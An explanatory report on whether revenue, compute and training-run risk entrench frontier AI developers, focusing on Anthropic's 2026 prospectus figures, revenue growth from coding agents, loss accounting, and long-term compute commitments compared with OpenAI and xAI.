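# Competition among frontier AI developers: whether revenue, computing power and failed training runs entrench the leaders

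## What a frontier developer buys, builds and sells

A frontier AI developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Their main products are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Building one takes researchers and a great deal of compute, meaning the computing power of AI chips. Developers pay for both with revenue from their last model and money from investors who expect the next one to attract more customers. A developer that is ahead can therefore raise more money to stay ahead. People in the industry already disagreed in 2023 about whether this would keep the leaders ahead permanently, and hundreds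 of billions of dollars in contracts now depend on the answer.

### From raw text to a product

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data. Given a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned a lot but is a poor assistant, because it may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

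Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people will pay for. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can post-train the same pretrained model several times, so one good pretraining run may support a series of products.

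Inference is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. The parameters stay fixed during inference, and the developer pays for chip time.

Compute therefore has three uses. Developers run experiments, mostly on smaller models, to find out which ideas work before they risk a big run on them. They then carry out the final training run, which produces the model itself, and use more compute to serve customers. In a footnote to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending and hardware, estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. For 2025, it estimated a roughly even split between all research and development and inference. The share used for experiments matters to rivals trying to catch up, because they can skip many of the failed experiments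 if they learn which ideas worked.

Anthropic devotes an even larger share of its compute to research. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, cites a serving cost of $2.4 billion from the same filing, which would be about 27% of the bill.

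Experiments and the final training run are fixed costs, meaning they stay the same however many people use the model. Data centres follow a similar pattern. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front and then only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By contrast, producing one more answer takes some electricity and a few seconds on a chip that is already running. In *The moat is moot*, the blogger Nicolas (2026) gives an average price of 52 cents per million tokens (about 750,000 English words) for closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, on the marketplace OpenRouter in October 2026.

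Kahn's figures imply that Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Nicolas cites an analyst who puts the cost at around 35 cents by also counting the compute for free users and the fees that Anthropic pays to cloud companies. Even if each answer costs little, a developer whose chips are all in use has to rent more capacity or take some away from its researchers to serve new customers. Still, economists associate a large fixed cost and a small cost per extra unit with natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

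### The developers, and whose chips they use

OpenAI started the AI boom with ChatGPT in November 2022 and now serves around a billion users. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, sells mostly to businesses. Google DeepMind builds Google's Gemini models, and Meta Superintelligence Labs builds models for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu are known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

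Frontier developers use different chips, so comparing their compute requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real workloads run slower than these peak speeds, by amounts that vary.

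| Developer | Where its compute comes from | Epoch AI's median estimate for December 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company's chips | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Rents, in 2025 mainly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
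| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Parent company's chips, plus some rented | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | Mostly its own data centres | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which can be converted fairly directly into a number of chips. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity, and OpenAI had reasons to understate it. Google and Meta do not publish what share of their chips goes to their frontier labs, so the ranges for those two are wide. The figures also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

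Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of global AI compute, by an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Young companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can limit their capital spending by renting from owners that have already paid for the buildings and chips. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, a small fraction of its compute bill, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

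But the companies that rent out compute also compete with the developers that rent it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own need for compute first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Partly to depend on them less, Anthropic has begun a programme named Anthropic Direct, in which it equips data centres for its own use and partners supply the land and power. Among developers that own data centres, Meta also rents some capacity, and xAI has leased all of Colossus 1, its first large data centre, to Anthropic.

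### How a lead could feed itself

Suppose a developer releases the best model on the market. Customers who need the best, such as companies that use it to write software, move their spending there. The developer's revenue rises, which makes investors willing to put in more. It spends the money on compute and researchers, runs more experiments than its rivals can, and attempts a larger or better-designed training run. If the run works, the next model is also ahead and the cycle repeats. The lead would tend to grow with each cycle because the leader can invest more than its rivals.

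In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI says that rapid revenue growth, and the funding that came with it, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the means to take a larger share of the world's compute. In 2026, Anthropic announced a funding round that included $15 billion from large cloud companies. The same announcement described new agreements, signed in the preceding weeks, for up to ten gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Such evidence cannot establish that more compute reliably yields a better model than the rivals'.

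Some developers also depend less than others on sales of one model to pay for the next. Google and Meta can fund their labs from advertising, so a weak model does not cut off the money for its successor. OpenAI and Anthropic have only investors' money to fall back on.

People usually track the revenue part of the loop by run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. In a fast-growing company, this differs greatly from the revenue earned over a year. Epoch AI put Anthropic's run rate at $30 billion by the end of March 2026. The company's actual revenue for the first quarter was about $4.7 billion, which follows from Tully's figures of $16.3 billion for the first half and $11.6 billion for the second quarter. The two numbers are compatible because $30 billion a year is $2.5 billion a month, a pace Anthropic reached only as the quarter ended.

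### Where the loop can break

Rivals can learn from a leading developer's work when researchers publish papers, change jobs or study each other's products. Knowledge that reaches competitors in these ways is called a spillover. Rivals can also copy more directly through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Either way, the follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's experiments without paying for them, and the leader has less time to charge a premium.

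A large training run can fail, meaning that the developer abandons it, restarts it, or finishes with a model too weak or too costly to deploy widely. By then the developer has used the compute and lost months in which competitors were also training. A big budget can pay for a second attempt but can't recover the lost time.

Turning money into working chips also takes time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install before it earned any revenue, though by late that year the wait was down to weeks. Supply was tight in 2026, and Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of rented chips rose by about 30%. A developer has to pay the market price for short-term compute if its customers arrive before its long-term capacity does. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in a single quarter, according to *Anthropic,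 Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which describes it as more expensive than long-term compute.

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn points out that many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic would still owe much of its future compute bill if they left. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered disappointing. He attributed this to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to rivals' and OpenAI's Astra was impressing users, though he mentioned seasonal effects as another possible cause. Growth that fast is weak evidence that customers are switching, but the quarter's results do suggest that growth depends on how a company's models compare with rivals' in a given month.

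### Two predictions from 2023

In the spring of 2023 Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In fundraising documents obtained by TechCrunch and quoted by AIwire (2023), Anthropic told investors it believed that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It also expected such models to begin automating large parts of the economy. The reasoning looks like the loop described above, with more revenue than any latecomer could match. But this was a sales pitch, and the prediction also gave investors a reason to invest quickly.

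At about the same time, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, was circulating a memo inside the company that came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Fortune (2023) identified him as the author. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the memo in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), with a note that the firm disagreed with it. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is an advantage that protects a business from competitors for a long time.

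Sernau began with LLaMA, a Meta language model whose parameters had leaked to the public that March. Within weeks, outsiders were improving it with a technique called low-rank adaptation. They trained a small set of adjustments instead of retraining every parameter. These adjustments were up to several thousand times smaller than a full update, cost about $100 to train, and could build on one another. Sernau thought that many people making cheap, quick improvements would outpace a large company that retrained giant models from scratch. He pointed to Koala, a $100 model from Berkeley that users preferred to ChatGPT, or liked equally, in more than half of comparisons. He added that secrecy would not help Google because its researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them.

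Sernau's examples were recent and small, and most began from a model that Meta had already paid to pretrain. His case therefore depended on someone continuing to give such models away, or on pretraining becoming cheap. Anthropic's prediction depended on every step of the loop working for several years in a row.

The two claims address slightly different questions. Anthropic wrote of "companies", so its prediction would hold if a small group pulled away from everyone else, even if the group's members kept changing places. Sernau compared the big developers with outsiders on tiny budgets and said little about whether one big developer could overtake another. Nicolas, writing in December 2026, thinks both the memo's critics and its admirers have been looking for the wrong thing, because what counts in a race is who stays ahead, not who holds a position. Anthropic was itself a follower when it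 predicted that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be beyond reach. ChatGPT was already a huge hit, and Anthropic still had to become one of those leaders.

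## Anthropic, 2024 to 2026: revenue turned into computing power

Anthropic's revenue grew from about $0.4 billion in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2024 figure follows from the 2025 revenue and the twelvefold growth that Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes the third-quarter figure from the S-1/A, the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November 2026. The 2026 results in the prospectus are unaudited.

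### Passing OpenAI

Early in 2026, Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's by the middle of the year if both kept growing at their past rates. Since each had passed a run rate of $1 billion, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast, because growth that fast often slows as companies get bigger, and Anthropic's had already slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025. In a December 2025 interview cited by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that passing OpenAI within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome.

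It took about five months. Anthropic's run rate in May 2026 was $47 billion, which is more than OpenAI had reached even by August.

Most of the figures below come from Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The latest ones for Anthropic are an estimate in *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, and a figure in blogger Michael Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026). The two entries marked "implied" are You and Bye's combined totals minus Anthropic's share.

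| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1bn | at most $6.5bn (implied) |
| August 2025 | no figure | $13bn |
| End of 2025 | $9bn | about $21bn (implied) |
| End of March 2026 | $30bn | no figure |
| May 2026 | $47bn | no figure |
| End of July to August 2026 | $65bn | just over $40bn |
| End of September 2026 | no figure | nearly $50bn (disputed) |
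| End of October 2026 | $80bn (estimate) | no figure |
| Late November 2026 | $81bn | "headed to" about $70bn |

Sources disagree about OpenAI's run rate in the autumn. In *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) cites market sources who put it at nearly $50 billion at the end of September, well below the $70 billion that people had been quoting. 吕 attributes the gap mainly to differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue, but this is hard to follow because both numbers describe OpenAI. A simpler explanation is that the higher number was probably a forecast that people repeated as if it were current. According to a Yicai headline from 9 October, OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. Parekh's wording, "headed to", fits that reading, and $50 billion is closer to the trend from August.

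### Gross and net revenue

The table's two columns also measure revenue slightly differently. Both companies sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue (gross reporting), while OpenAI counts only the part it receives (net reporting).

If a bank buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. If OpenAI made the same sale through a cloud partner on the same terms, it would record $80 of revenue and no such cost. Both would keep $80, but Anthropic's reported revenue would be 25% higher. The analyst firm Futurum Group warned in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that recording the full sale as revenue inflates Anthropic's headline figures compared with those of companies that report net.

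In August, Anthropic's run rate was about $25 billion higher than OpenAI's. To cancel that lead, cloud companies would have had to keep 38% of everything Anthropic sold, including what it sold directly to customers. That seems very unlikely, so Anthropic was almost certainly ahead. Late November is less clear, because if OpenAI really had reached $70 billion by then, an average cut of 14% would have put the companies level.

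Full-year revenue figures are better than run rates, and they show how far behind OpenAI Anthropic started. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, almost three times Anthropic's. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats that number as reported rather than filed, because the journalist Ed Zitron made the accounts public and the Financial Times then verified them.

### Coding agents

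Anthropic's growth came mainly from coding agents, programs that let a language model carry out a software task from start to finish. Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released its first Codex agent two months later. If a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, it reads the project's files, edits them and runs tests to check the fix.

Every step of such a task uses tokens, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. A company can therefore spend many times more on Claude without adding users, by giving it longer or harder tasks. Anthropic reported that its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. According to Sacra, they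 accounted for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest.

The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests that coding agents drove it. Quarterly revenue grew by 48% in the last three months of 2025, then by 132% and 144% in the next two quarters. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, late in 2025. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 had brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 then took the company to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold the following year. Anthropic's growth has also slowed, to 47% in the third quarter of 2026 (earlier press reports had put it at 45%). Four quarters at that rate would still more than quadruple revenue.

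Claude Code's sales account for only part of the surge. Its run rate was $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital, while Anthropic's total rose by $21 billion in the first quarter. But programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools. InterCapital cites survey data that put Claude's share of businesses' coding work at 42% to 54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI.

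None of this commits customers for long. Many companies use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Sacra, and move work between them when a new release makes one better than the other. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing legal product. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue in the previous three months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports Anthropic's estimate that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

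### Compute spending as a share of revenue

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You of Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, but from a higher base. Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic's third-quarter spending was equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year.

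Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its compute bill:

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $0.4bn | $1.7bn–2.3bn (rough estimate) | about 450–600% |
| 2025 | $4.6bn | about $7.3bn | about 160% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% |

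The row for 2024 has by far the weakest evidence. Its upper end comes from internal projections, reported by the website Aigazine, that put server spending at around 600% of revenue that year. The same projections had the share falling to 140% in 2025, so the actual result was a little worse than planned. The lower end for 2024 assumes that the 2023 figure of $433 million grew fourfold, in line with the average since then. The 2025 compute figure comes from the Yicai report, and the 2026 figures are derived from those Sacra took from the S-1/A.

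In 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.60 on compute for every dollar it received from customers. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents, so customer revenue covered all of its compute costs and left money for other expenses.

The share rose again in the third quarter because Anthropic needed more chips than its long-term contracts supplied. Short-term compute, which was more expensive, made up about half of the bill, so spending probably grew faster than the amount of compute the company could use.

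### Research, customers and staff

Few developers publish enough to show how they spend their money. Epoch AI broke down the costs of three. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, disclosed their costs when they listed their shares in January 2026. For the third, Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports of the company's projections for 2025 and called the result somewhat speculative.

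| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included under staff | 27% | 15% |
| Revenue as a share of expenses | 46% | 17% | 9% |

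All three spent more on research compute than on anything else. They differed most in inference, where Anthropic had many more paying customers to serve. A young developer has to pay for research before it has much to sell. Zhipu's revenue, for example, covered less than a tenth of its expenses.

Later figures suggest that the Anthropic column is too low. Almazora's report gives an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which, with revenue of $4.6 billion, implies expenses of at least $12.6 billion. Compute accounts for only about half a billion of the difference between that and the column's total, so most of it must be staff and other costs. The projections may have left out employees' pay in shares, for example. Based on the higher total, compute was at most 58% of expenses in 2025. It was 56% in the third quarter of 2026.

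Anthropic's employees are individually expensive, but it has few of them for a company of its size. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, both higher than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, as Cape Fear Advisors calculates. Revenue covered about 38% of OpenAI's costs that year and at most 36% of Anthropic's, so the two companies depended on investors to a similar degree just before Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's.

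### Most of the loss is not cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue. In the third quarter, its net loss was $23.3 billion, but its entire compute bill was $9.9 billion, and its revenue was much higher than that. Computing costs therefore can't have largely driven the quarter's loss, contrary to what Rubio-Licht (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*.

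Most of the loss comes from convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the company's value triples, those shares are worth $3 billion. The company now owes the investor that much, so it records a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid out no cash. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, and this rise increased its reported losses.

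| | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | more than $8bn | $1.3bn | $0.6bn |
| Charges on convertible notes and similar financing | about $34bn | $94.3bn | $21.9bn |
| Other items | little or none | $8.5bn | $0.8bn |
| Net loss | about $42bn | $104.0bn | $23.3bn |

The net loss and accounting charge for 2025 come from Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, and the 2026 figures come from Sacra. The "other items" are what remains after subtraction.

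The operating result is a better guide to the business because it leaves out the charges on convertible notes. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss on the expensive short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. That charge also used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

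Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that also leaves out pay in shares. By that measure, its profit was 15% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. Pay in shares is still a cost to the other shareholders, whose stakes shrink, so the adjusted margin makes the company look somewhat more profitable than it is.

Operating cash flow is a direct test of whether customers can keep the company going. Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a net outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

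### Investors paid first

Before 2026, Anthropic got most of its money from investors, who were paying for compute in the hope that revenue would follow. Sacra puts its total funding up to May 2026 at about $125 billion, including $30 billion raised in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. That leaves about $30 billion from earlier years, roughly six times what customers paid in 2024 and 2025 combined.

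As revenue grew, investors put in far more than before, even though Anthropic needed less help with its current bills. In the first nine months of 2026, customers brought in $33.2 billion and investors $95 billion. Much of this money was still unspent at the end of September, when Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. This reserve helps it sign contracts for computing capacity years ahead.

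Anthropic then sold shares to the public on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sum was more than twice what its customers had paid in nine months. Nearly all of it was for the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3% of the shares and the company planned to sell the rest, at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic later enlarged the offering.

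In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic, Hutcheson (2026) concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. The share sale supports that view. But investors are also enthusiastic about OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival. According to the Yicai report, OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March 2026, more than Anthropic's two private rounds that year combined. By October it was seeking about $30 billion more. Although OpenAI was losing its lead in revenue during those months, it could still raise money on a scale that Anthropic matched only by going public. Parekh puts both companies' values at about $1.2 trillion in late November.

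### From a better model to more chips

After Opus 4.5 came out late in 2025, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. The $65 billion round followed in May. Less than a year after the model's release, its success had almost tripled Anthropic's quarterly compute spending, from $3.4 billion at the start of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Spending might have risen sooner if more chips had been available in the spring, when Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* described a shortage of capacity as a limit on the company's growth.

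The loop worked this quickly for a company that had started behind. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic, by Epoch AI's median estimates, as well as more revenue and a much better-known product. Anthropic overtook it in 2026 with a product that businesses were willing to pay a great deal for, so OpenAI's size was not enough to secure its lead.

It is less clear that more compute leads to a better model than the rivals'. In late November 2026, the two companies' best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index of capability, Parekh reports, and they had the same list price. Anthropic had been spending at its new level for only a few months by then, so the extra compute may not have had time to make a difference. You and Bye also leave open whether revenue will keep jumping each time models become capable of a new kind of work,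 or level off as the market fills up. If it keeps jumping, the leader will have more money to prepare for the next jump, but a follower whose models can do the new work first could overtake it, as Anthropic did with coding agents.

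## Buying capacity years ahead: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had more demand than its chips could serve. Developers usually order chips a year or more before using them, and Anthropic had placed its orders when its revenue was a small fraction of what it became. OpenAI had ordered more than Anthropic, and xAI had built more capacity than it could use. All three had either spent money on their own buildings or signed purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for chips or data-centre capacity in future years.

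### Why developers order so early

Parekh's rule of thumb is that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion or more and usually takes over two years to build. Epoch AI estimated a lower cost of $38 billion. The builder needs a site, a grid connection and permits. Opposition from local governments and shortages of parts can also delay construction, according to 龙玥's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Memory chips are one such part. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites an analyst's forecast that AI would use more than half of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

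Builders also need long contracts to raise money, because lenders want a tenant who has already promised to pay. The tenant therefore has to sign before construction is finished, and often before it starts. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so it may still be paying for that electricity after replacing the chips several times.

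### What each mistake costs

Suppose a developer needs $2 of compute for every $3 of revenue. It expects revenue of $90 billion next year and orders $60 billion of capacity, but customers spend only $45 billion. Half of the capacity sits idle, and the developer is $15 billion short before paying any staff. If it had ordered $30 billion of capacity, it could have served the same customers and had $15 billion left.

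The next time, the developer is cautious and orders $30 billion of capacity, but demand turns out to be $90 billion. It can serve only half of that, so it receives $45 billion and again has $15 billion left. A $60 billion order would have left it with $30 billion.

| Capacity ordered | Demand | Revenue | Left after paying for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60bn | $90bn | $90bn | $30bn |
| $60bn | $45bn | $45bn | –$15bn |
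| $30bn | $90bn | $45bn | $15bn |
| $30bn | $45bn | $45bn | $15bn |

Ordering too much costs the developer $30 billion compared with the right order, and ordering too little costs it $15 billion. A developer that cares only about next year's profit should therefore place the larger order only if high demand is at least twice as likely as low demand.

But customers who can't get service may move to a rival for good, so ordering too little capacity could cost the developer more than one year's profit on those customers. The developer could also rent extra chips at short notice. In this example, it could pay up to 50% above the long-term price without losing money on the additional customers.

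A developer that orders too many chips loses no money if it can rent out the idle ones for as much as it pays for them. That is plausible when its customers have gone to a rival, because the rival will need more chips. If demand for AI has fallen everywhere, other developers will have spare chips too, and nobody will pay much for them.

### OpenAI ordered early

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more work per watt.

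In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the company had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and planned to have 30 by 2030. A source told Kim that OpenAI could see where another 14 gigawatts might come from. About a quarter of the target still had no identified supplier.

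By September, OpenAI had raised its forecast of compute spending through 2030 from $665 billion to roughly $750 billion, though a forecast is easier to change than a signed contract.

The memo also estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 3 to 4 at the end of 2026, and 7 to 8 at the end of 2027. OpenAI wanted investors to see a widening gap, and it wrote the memo before Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would leave little or no gap.

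Ordering compute early helped OpenAI that spring. When Anthropic restricted use of Claude at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. But Axios also cites a Bloomberg report that heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for OpenAI's shares. Some investors thought the company had taken on too much risk.

### Anthropic ordered less and ran short

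In December 2025, Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit that month, Dario Amodei described the company as planning around a scenario near the 10th percentile, one that growth should beat about nine times out of ten, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

He defended this caution on a podcast in February 2026. He said Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" and that he had the impression some of them had not "written down the spreadsheet". According to Axios, he also said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. If a company growing as fast as Anthropic orders compute for another tenfold rise in revenue and the growth comes a year late, it still has to pay for the compute on schedule, with a tenth of the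 revenue it planned for.

A company that orders for a 10th-percentile scenario should expect to run short of chips most of the time, but the size of the shortage seems to have been unexpected. Pau reports in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* that demand for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company.

Paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and Anthropic scheduled training around the busiest hours. According to Second Thoughts, the company's attempts to free up capacity also accidentally made Claude Code perform worse at least three times, and one of these problems took more than a month to fix.

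Anthropic responded by signing contracts quickly. Between October 2025 and September 2026, it made deals for at least 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, worth up to $517 billion over about ten years, according to a count by The Information. Amazon and Google accounted for 11 gigawatts. Anthropic also agreed to pay two smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale, $80 billion over six years.

Anthropic's own total, which includes leases as well as purchases, was higher. The company reported $895.4 billion of commitments in its amended prospectus on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. Of the later total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

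| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Future capacity | 30 gigawatts planned by 2030 | at least 14.8 gigawatts contracted, delivered over several years |
| Spending through 2030 | about $750bn (forecast) | $451.6bn (commitments from October 2026) |

OpenAI plans to spend more than Anthropic this decade. Anthropic's $900.9 billion exceeds OpenAI's $750 billion, but it covers fifteen more years. Anthropic has committed to two and a half times as much through 2030 as it planned in December 2025 to spend through 2029.

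### How firm the commitments are

Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). But it pays only as the suppliers deliver, so a delay in opening a data centre also delays payment.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less certain. In those agreements, either someone has a right to terminate or the supplier still needs financing, buildings or permits, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027, so it can't rely on those agreements to relieve a shortage before then.

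Anthropic also reduces its risk through Anthropic Direct. For these data centres, it secures land and power early but waits to order the chips, which make up most of the cost, until it has a better idea of how many it needs. This exposes it to chip shortages but limits how much it would waste if demand were lower than expected.

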